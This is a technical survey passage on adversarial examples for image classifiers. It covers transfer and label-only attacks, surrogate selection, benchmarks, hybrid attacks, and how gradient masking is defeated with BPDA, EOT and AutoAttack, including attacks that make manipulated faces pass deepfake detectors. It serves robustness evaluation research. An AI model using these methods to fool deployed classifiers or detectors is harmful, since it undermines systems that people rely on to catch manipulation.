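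With no noise, PopSkipJump uses about 10% more queries than HopSkipJump. Its perturbations stayed nearly the same size against victims that randomly cropped their inputs, added noise to them or switched off parts of the network, but the number of queries rose with the noise, in some cases to about a million per image. HopSkipJump with majority voting needed far more queries to get the same results, partly because it samples at a very small radius, where a noisy victim's labels are close to random. Giving it PopSkipJump's larger radius greatly improved it, though PopSkipJump still needed fewer queries.

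## Can an attack work without querying the victim?

Every label-only attack has to query the victim, but a transfer attack sends it only the finished image. The attacker makes this image by running a white-box attack, such as PGD, on a surrogate model. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others.

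Suppose an attacker doesn't know the toy classifier's weights, (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), but has a surrogate with weights (1.5, −1, −0.5, −1) and a constant of 0.55. The surrogate classifies the clean image correctly, with a score of 0.10. The best ℓ∞ perturbation against the surrogate lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the other three by ε. At ε = 8/255, this lowers the surrogate's score to −0.025 and fools it. But the victim's third weight has the opposite sign, so raising the third pixel raises the victim's score. The victim's score therefore falls by 4ε instead of 5ε, to 0.025, and the attack fails. In whole steps of 1/255, this attack needs ε = 10/255 to fool the victim, while a white-box attack needs 8/255.

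A wrong sign on pixel i reduces the drop in the victim's score by 2ε|wᵢ|, so errors on pixels with larger weights weaken the attack more. If the surrogate had the first sign wrong instead of the third, the victim's score would fall by only ε, and the attack would need a budget of 39/255.

### Where the surrogate comes from

The simplest surrogate is a public model trained for the same task. An attacker can also train one on their own data. Neither requires contact with the victim. Researchers use such surrogates to attack commercial models that answer questions about images and whose weights are private.

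The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* queries the victim to train its surrogate. The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the victim's labels for them and trains a surrogate on those labels. They then create new images by moving the old ones in directions that change the surrogate's output quickly, get labels for these and retrain. After that, the attack looks the same as any other transfer attack, and the attacker can reuse the surrogate on any number of images without further queries. The score-based and label-only attacks in the previous two sections need new queries for each image.

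### Why do perturbations transfer?

If both models are close to linear near the image, the condition for transfer is simple. Let g be the victim's input gradient and θ the angle between it and the surrogate's. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

A white-box perturbation of ℓ2 length ε has an effect of ε‖g‖₂ to first order, where g is the victim's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient is at an angle θ to g, a transferred perturbation of the same length has an effect of ε‖g‖₂ cos θ, so it has to be 1/cos θ times as long to match. For the toy classifier and its surrogate, cos θ is 0.90, which raises the required length from 0.055 to 0.061.

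*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) summarises three factors that Ambra Demontis and colleagues proposed as affecting whether an attack transfers. The size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient both appear in the formula. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss surface would change between training runs. If it would change a lot, an attack may exploit quirks of one run that no other model shares.

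Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, provide some evidence on alignment between models. They marked each pixel value in an image as one that raises the loss, lowers it or hardly matters, and compared these maps across eight ImageNet classifiers. The maps of the four classifiers trained to resist attacks were similar to each other, while those of the four undefended classifiers had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust ones. After adjusting for how easy each victim was to fool directly, they also found that PGD examples at 4/255 transferred better among the robust classifiers than between other pairs.

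An attack transfers only if the two models' gradients align. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers an explanation for why separately trained models should have similar gradients. It argues that networks rely on patterns that people don't use, which predict an image's class well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. To test this, Ilyas et al. perturbed each training image until one network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels were wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class. Any network trained on similar data has a reason to learn the same patterns and can be fooled through them.

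### How similar does the surrogate have to be?

If shared patterns explain transfer, it should be stronger between models with similar training data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested this on models that classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. Each detector served as a surrogate for all the others, giving 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs. The attacker tried to make 2,000 manipulated images pass as authentic with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

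The experiments used two attacks, CW-EOT and a version of AutoAttack. CW-EOT minimises a Carlini-Wagner margin averaged over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and victim share one property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
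| Same architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. The CW-EOT column fits the explanation based on shared patterns, since training data mattered more than architecture. The AutoAttack column fits it less well, perhaps because AutoAttack relies more on details of one architecture, which random rotations and shifts would disrupt. Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or features to check this. They also trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

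Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between models with the same architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist attacks, using each as the surrogate for the other. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD examples from the ordinary network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, and those from the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

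Attacks also transferred poorly between most individual pairs of deepfake detectors. AutoAttack and CW-EOT each fooled their own surrogate on more than 99% of images, but their average success rates against all the other detectors were 7.2% and 19.5%, respectively. The average rose to 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any eligible surrogate, produced a version that fooled the victim. They excluded surrogates that had the victim's architecture or whose training data included all of the victim's manipulated images.

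The last figure shows how misleading a test with one surrogate can be, but no attacker could expect to achieve it without querying the victim. It is based on the best of 60 to 80 versions of each image, depending on the victim. An attacker who doesn't know which version will work has to make dozens of queries, submitting the versions one after another and checking the answers.

For an owner testing a model against transfer attacks, Cox and Bunzel suggest choosing some surrogates that are similar to the model and some that are not. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so Cox and Bunzel propose treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They report no experiments on whether surrogates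 chosen this way reveal more weaknesses than randomly chosen ones. An attacker can't use the method, because it requires the victim's internal activations.

### Making perturbations transfer better

The strongest white-box attack is often a poor transfer attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than 100 transfer attacks in a common setup, most of them with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative untargeted attacks. The table shows some of the results, and its last column averages the success rates on seven other undefended networks, three convolutional and four transformer-based. The benchmark's own averages also include ResNet-50, which makes every attack look more transferable than it is.

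| Attack | What it does | ResNet-50 | Seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum, corrected with gradients at nearby images | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| MEF | Looks for a region where the loss stays high all around | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| DIM | Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% |
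| BSR | Momentum, with blocks of the image shuffled and rotated | 99.0% | 84.5% |
| OPS | Combines random transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten doubled the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate but cut it by almost a third on other networks. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this overfitting by averaging gradients.

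**Momentum** averages over steps. MI-FGSM keeps a running direction v and updates it at each step:

v ← μv + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

At each step, MI-FGSM moves each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of v, a running sum of gradients. μ sets how much of the previous v is kept. Gradient components that keep the same sign across steps build up in v, while those that alternate cancel out. VMI-FGSM and several later attacks also average gradients at points around the current image.

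With **input transformations**, the attacker resizes, shifts or rotates copies of the image before computing the gradient and averages over them, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. More varied transformations generally worked better, and transforming parts of the image separately worked better than transforming it as a whole.

**Ensembles** average over surrogates. Suppose the attacker on the toy classifier has a second surrogate with weights (2, 0.5, 1.5, −1), whose second sign is wrong. A perturbation computed from this surrogate alone needs a budget of 13/255 to succeed. The average of the two surrogates is (1.75, −0.25, 0.5, −1), which has every sign right because each surrogate's wrong sign is outweighed by the other's correct one, so the attack succeeds at 8/255.

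Real ensembles also help. With momentum and ResNet-50 alone, the average success rate on the four transformers was 22.8%. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised it to 54.4%. The results of Wang, Ge and colleagues don't support their conclusion that ensembles should adapt each surrogate's weight or otherwise adjust the gradients instead of simply averaging. Of the four methods they cite, three scored between 54% and 55% on the transformers and the fourth scored 40%. But sampling many variants of the surrogates raised the average to 71%.

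The benchmark's main criticism is that new attacks often look better than they are because their evaluations omit strong competitors. Several attacks published after VMI-FGSM perform worse than it does, and some input-transformation methods had been compared only with gradient methods, which are usually weaker. Some studies also test perturbations without saving them as image files, which skips the 8-bit rounding that could weaken them.

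The benchmark has similar weaknesses. It fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so an attack that averages over many copies can use far more computation than MI-FGSM. It also counts every wrong label as a success. Almost every attack with an ordinary surrogate scored at least 39% on the adversarially trained victim, including attacks that hardly worked on other victims. Most of those successes are probably images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack.

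The budget of 16/255 also makes the attacks look more effective than they would at a smaller budget. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS from an ordinary ResNet-50, using only images that every model classified correctly, its average success rate on three other networks was 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

An untargeted attack can succeed even if the surrogate and the victim misclassify the image differently, so general damage to the image can be enough. General damage is rarely enough for a targeted attack, because both models must assign the image to the chosen class. The same features must therefore indicate that class in both models.

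Examples made on the ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled the transformers 54.4% of the time when any mistake counted, but produced the chosen class less than 1% of the time. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests with a budget of 16/255, targeted PGD produced the chosen class for 99.4% of images on its ResNet-50 surrogate, but for none on three other networks. OPS, the best of the seven attacks they tried, averaged 11.7%.

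Those tests used only ten steps, which may be too few. With 300 steps at the same budget, L2T, the best targeted attack in the February 2026 benchmark, averaged 77.6% on the seven undefended networks. L2T learns which transformations to apply as it runs. Although it wasn't designed for targeted attacks, it beat Everywhere, the best of the input transformations designed for them, on all seven networks.

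Defended victims remain very hard to attack this way. Against the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack but one reached the chosen class on at most 0.3% of images. The exception, OPS, reached it on 45%, which is hard to explain because OPS did worse on the undefended networks.

### Should the surrogate be a robust model?

Two recent studies disagree about whether a model trained to resist attacks makes a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) evaluated nine attacks on 181 models. It found that the attacker usually does best with a defended surrogate against a defended victim and an undefended surrogate against an undefended victim. The table gives the average increase in the victims' error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate has middling robustness.

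| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended victims | CIFAR-10, defended victims | ImageNet, undefended victims | ImageNet, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained (robust) surrogates produce more effective attacks than ordinary ones against both robust and ordinary victims. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each with and without adversarial training. On ImageNet, switching from ordinary to robust surrogates reduced the accuracy of robust victims from 48.1% to 13.2% and of ordinary victims from 32.9% to 26.6%.

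The studies therefore disagree only about undefended victims, probably mainly because their perturbation budgets differed. Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet, and Awad and colleagues used 16/255. A robust surrogate is hard to fool with a small perturbation, so the attacker often has nothing useful to transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that at 4/255, PGD fooled a robust Swin-B, a type of transformer, on only 32.4% of images even with full access, and that adversarial examples transferred poorly from robust to undefended classifiers. At 16/255, PGD examples from the same Swin-B fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that perturbations this large damage the image's content, which would affect almost any model.

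The surrogates also differed. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to resist perturbations of only 2/255, so an attack at 16/255 had eight times the budget they were trained to resist. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One of their nine attacks, LGV, retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which probably removes much of its robustness. With LGV, a defended surrogate worked nearly as well as an undefended one against undefended CIFAR-10 models, raising their error rate by 86 percentage points rather than 92.

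The similarity of the architectures also matters. Some of Awad and colleagues' results go against their general conclusion. An ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while a robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Ordinary surrogates also did better within the EfficientNet and ViT families. A robust surrogate therefore seems most useful when the victim is robust, or when the budget is large and the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Neither study tested the budget's effect directly by varying it alone.

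### Should owners disclose their defences?

If attackers gain by using a surrogate that matches the victim, revealing whether a model is defended could help them. Fenaux and colleagues analyse this as a game in which the owner chooses a defended or undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate. The table gives the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also uses gradients at nearby images.

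| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An owner who announces a defended model faces a defended surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. An owner who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random. If the model is undefended with probability q, the attacker's two options are equally good when

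58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.215. The expected error rate is then 36.07%, so disclosure costs 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure made the owner worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the cost was 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

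These disadvantages for the attacker are too small to be a good argument for secrecy. The owner can create them only by using an undefended model some of the time, which would be a bad trade if anyone could attack it with queries. An owner who always defends the model gains nothing in this game by keeping the defence secret, because a rational attacker will assume there is one.

Secrecy helps more when attackers guess wrong about whether the victim is defended. In the table, an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate against a defended victim loses 6.4 points. Researchers have often made the same mistake when testing defences. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the error rate, compared with 17.2 for the best attack from a defended surrogate. Published evaluations that use only undefended surrogates can therefore make a defence look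 much stronger than it is.

### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker who can make a few queries can combine the two approaches. They can start a query-based attack from the transferred image, or use the surrogate to decide what to try first, as GreedyPixel does.

On the toy classifier, the perturbation from the first surrogate fails at 8/255. The attacker can then reverse one pixel's change at a time. Reversing the first or the second doesn't change the label, but reversing the third does, so the attack succeeds on its fourth query and needs only labels. The sign search in the section on scores needed seven queries from an uninformed start and also needed the scores.

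A third kind of hybrid attack repeatedly corrects the surrogate. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that such an attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds under certain assumptions. For each image x, the attack works as follows.

1. Ask the victim to label x and the 299 images closest to it in a random sample of 10,000.
2. Train a small surrogate on the answers.
3. Run MI-FGSM on the surrogate to find an adversarial example z within distance ε of x.
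4. Submit z to the victim and stop if it works.
5. Otherwise, add z and the victim's answer to the training data. Restrict the next search to points near z, within s times the distance between z and the previous candidate, where s is slightly less than 1. Return to step 2.

The proof makes three assumptions about the surrogate in every round:

- It agrees with the victim on all its training images, and half the gap between its two highest probabilities is always more than some m > 0.
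- Its gradients are bounded, so moving every pixel by at most r changes each probability by at most γr.
- The white-box attack always finds an adversarial example for it in the region that remains.

Each candidate is closer to the previous one than the last pair were to each other, so after k failures the next candidate is at most sᵏε from the one before it. Once

sᵏε < m/γ

the two candidates are too close for the surrogate to give them different labels. The surrogate misclassifies the new candidate, because the attack on it succeeded, so it must misclassify the previous one in the same way. But the previous candidate is now in the training data, where the surrogate agrees with the victim. The victim must therefore have misclassified it too, and the attack would already have stopped. So the attack can't go on failing after this point.

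The theorem depends heavily on its third assumption. At 7/255, the toy classifier has no adversarial example near the clean image, so every attack on it fails. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions can't all hold in that case. As failed candidates accumulate with correct labels, the surrogate will eventually have no adversarial example left in the region, or will need ever steeper gradients to produce one. The attacker can check whether each round meets the assumptions as it happens, but can't know in advance that the next one will. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an adversarial example for any given victim and budget.

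The number of rounds can also be large. With Chistyakova and Pautov's values of s = 0.99 and ε = 0.125, the bound would be about 480 rounds if m were 0.1 and γ were 100. Their ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries per image, and the first step used 300 of them.

In practice, the attack found an adversarial example for all 100 test images on each victim, with smaller average ℓ∞ distances than the attacks it was compared with. On ImageNet with labels only, the average was 0.153 for ResNet-50 and 0.165 for a transformer, compared with 0.180 and 0.190 for GeoDA, the closest competitor. But these distances are about 40/255, far above the usual budgets. They also exceed 0.125, the limit the search is meant to stay within, perhaps because the practical version starts each search from a randomly shifted copy of the image. On CIFAR-10, the averages were between 0.050 and 0.070, also above the usual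 budget of 0.031. Square Attack's distances are a weak basis for comparison because it doesn't try to make its perturbations small.

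## Does more access always make an attack stronger?

In most experiments, attackers with the weights do best, followed by those with scores, those with only labels, and those with no contact with the model. But some classifiers resist a gradient attack but fail against a simple random search, usually because their gradients are misleading.

### The same victim under different attacks

A fair comparison of access levels holds the victim and the budget fixed. Mądry and colleagues did this with their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.3% accuracy on clean images. They computed perturbations on the network itself, on an independently trained copy, and on a copy trained only on clean images. The table gives the victim's accuracy at ε = 8/255.

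| Attack | On the victim itself | On the PGD-trained copy | On the normally trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not tested |

Seven-step PGD lowered the victim's accuracy by 37 points when it used the victim's own gradients, by 23 with the first copy's and by about one with the second's. An attacker who knew the architecture and the training data but not that the victim had trained on PGD examples would have had almost no effect on its accuracy. The last row shows a pattern also seen in transfer attacks, where the attack that does the most damage to the model it was computed on does less damage to other models.

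Ilyas and colleagues instead varied what a querying attacker sees. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

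The attack in the middle row can measure the target class's probability only while that class ranks first, so it starts from a photograph of the target class and tightens the limit around x in stages. The label-only attack does the same, but this one can apply NES to a real probability instead of a substitute score.

With only 100 images, a success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%. The results therefore don't show that the label-only attack fails more often than the attack that sees a single probability. The difference in queries is much clearer. Hiding all but the top probability multiplied the median number of queries by four, and hiding that one too multiplied it by another 54. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the median attack would have risen from about $28 to about $6,500.

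Those factors depend on the algorithms of 2018 and on the difficulty of targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at the same budget, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries with scores, and the newer DPAttack needed a median of 39 with labels alone. The two studies used different images, but hiding the scores clearly increases the number of queries by a much smaller factor in that setting.

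The networks in those two comparisons are old. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on much stronger ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates against two models trained to resist attacks. LGV computed its perturbations on an undefended surrogate.

| Attack | Access to the victim | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
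| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| LGV | None | 2.9% | 1.0% |

On both models, attacks with more access succeed more often. However, LGV succeeded 90% of the time on an undefended ResNet-50, so an attacker without access can do very well against an undefended model.

A good surrogate can make up for some missing access. BASES, a hybrid attack, uses the victim's responses to weight several surrogates. With ordinary surrogates, it fooled Swin-L on 1.3% of images. When Djilani and colleagues gave it robust surrogates, including a smaller model from Swin-L's designers, its success rate rose to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's.

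Djilani and colleagues also conclude that robustness to white-box attacks is a useful guide to robustness to black-box ones, but their results include an exception. One victim, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, ranks second among the nine they tested against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with much lower white-box robustness. They suspect that its ordinary half shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates.

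### What access guarantees

An attacker who has the weights can also run every black-box attack, with unlimited queries to their own copy of the victim. The set of attacks available with the weights therefore contains the set available without them:

lowest accuracy over all white-box attackers' options ≤ lowest accuracy over all black-box attackers' options

For any victim and budget, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, provided that the white-box attacker has the whole system, including its preprocessing, and enough computing time. A particular gradient attack can still be weaker than a particular black-box one.

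At ε = 10/255, an attacker who sees only the score can fool the toy classifier with the extra unit, while FGSM fails, leaving the score at 0.064. The score-only attacker moves one pixel at a time by 10/255. If the first direction doesn't lower the score, they try the opposite one, and if neither does, they leave the pixel alone. They end up moving the first, third and fourth pixels, which lowers the score to −0.007 after at most nine queries.

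PGD succeeds on the same image, so the inequality holds. But an evaluator who had run only FGSM would have wrongly called the classifier robust.

### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking can come from a step that has no useful derivative, from randomness, or from saturation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, whether intended or not. The paper also describes general ways to recover a useful gradient.

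Rounding is a simple non-differentiable step. Suppose the toy classifier's owner rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before computing the score. The clean image's values are already multiples of 0.02, so rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, every derivative is zero, and FGSM has no gradient signs to use. The adversarial example still exists, because the usual perturbation of 8/255 moves each pixel by 0.031, which rounding increases to 0.04. The score then falls to −0.05, compared with −0.007 without rounding.

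To attack such a model, an evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real classifier forwards but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes an image, so the evaluator can treat it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. On the toy classifier, this recovers the original gradient, and FGSM works again. On a deep network, the gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attack works much worse if the evaluator also uses the approximation on the forward pass.

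With a random defence, such as resizing each image by a random amount, the gradient is different every time. A step that suits one draw may be wrong for the next. The evaluator therefore tries to raise the average loss over all the random transformations t that the victim might apply, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))]

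In practice, attackers average the gradients from several draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against one defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Saturation made defensive distillation look secure, and it can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues whose logits were so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, which made PGD almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

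Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop, for example to clean the image before classifying it. An evaluator can use BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass, or describe the image with different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each came with a claim of robustness to white-box attacks but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation budgets.

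The table shows four of the seven. The budget is 0.031 in ℓ∞, except for the input transformations, which the researchers tested under ℓ2.

| Defence | What obscures the gradient | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Each pixel value becomes a string of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random steps rebuild the image | over 60% | 0% |
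| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A generative model cleans the image in a long loop | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the third defence had considered a stronger attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT made this attack practical, and it caused the model to classify every image as the attacker's chosen target class.

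The partly defeated defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one a generative model can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy.

One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors hadn't intended it as a defence. Nine papers from one conference also can't establish a general failure rate, but they do show that expert reviewers accepted robustness results that depended on weak attacks.

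### Why a black-box win is a warning sign

If a black-box attack fools a victim more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that the black-box attack found. The accuracy measured with the white-box attack is therefore too high, and a likely reason is that the gradients it uses are unreliable.

In the original thermometer-encoding results, a transfer attack was already stronger than the white-box attack. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. A BPDA attack later reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than that of adversarial training without the encoding.

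*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists four other signs, and each describes something that shouldn't happen if the gradient attack works properly:

- a single step does better than many steps;
- an attack with no limit on size fails on some images;
- random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none;
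- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating a defence that shows none of the five signs as free of obfuscation. Their main concern is defences that add random noise to the network. The original paper had already included a warning that the list might not cover every case. A black-box attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, and its failure then doesn't reveal obfuscation even if it is present.

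### AutoAttack

By 2020, broken defences were so common that Croce and Hein saw little value in a robustness figure without an independent test. Even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could test a defence incorrectly, because each new defence needed its own attack settings. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model.

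1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), run for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly steps towards a linear approximation of the class boundary, with the same nine targets.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

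The DLR loss deals with saturation. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the logit margin, and the denominator cancels the logits' overall scale. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.14 and the DLR loss is −0.5. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the cross-entropy rounds to zero, while the DLR loss is still −0.5. Aiming at nine classes in turn also helps. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the targeted version found lower accuracies than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12 percentage points.

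The first three attacks all use gradients, so a model with useless gradients could defeat them. Square Attack only checks whether a random change lowered the margin, so it can still make progress on such a model. The next table compares the attacks on five networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The figures are accuracies, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

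| Victim | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

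On the first network, the three gradient attacks give similar results and the black-box attack is much weaker, as expected without masking. On the Atzmon and Pang networks, Square Attack easily beats Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but gradient attacks with a different loss beat Square Attack. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy for the Pang network, when the true figure is zero. Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under ℓ∞.

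The Xiao network is a more serious case, because Square Attack beat every gradient attack and FAB failed on every image. The network's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. All four attacks together did better than Square Attack alone, so the gradient attacks must have succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 models without randomness. The difference was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

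### When random search beats gradients

Square Attack had the lowest accuracy of the four attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied for the lowest on the ninth. The gradients may still have been useful. Researchers had worked for years to find better white-box attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, and the best of them reduced accuracy to 88.13%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 88.25% with far less human effort, using 50 runs of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries each.

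The same training method shows masking more clearly when the network is tested under a different norm. Mądry and colleagues trained the network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, but they also tested it under ℓ2 with PGD and found quite good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the ℓ2 test with several attacks, giving the black-box ones 10,000 queries.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
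|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At ε = 3.0, a single run of Square Attack left the network with almost no accuracy, so most of the robustness measured with PGD wasn't real. The large gain from 100 restarts also hints at this, since PGD shouldn't depend so heavily on its starting point. Better white-box attacks close only part of the gap. At a budget of 2.0, the combined minimum-norm attacks of Rony and colleagues left an MNIST network of this kind with 38.6% accuracy, still more than twice the accuracy left by Square Attack.

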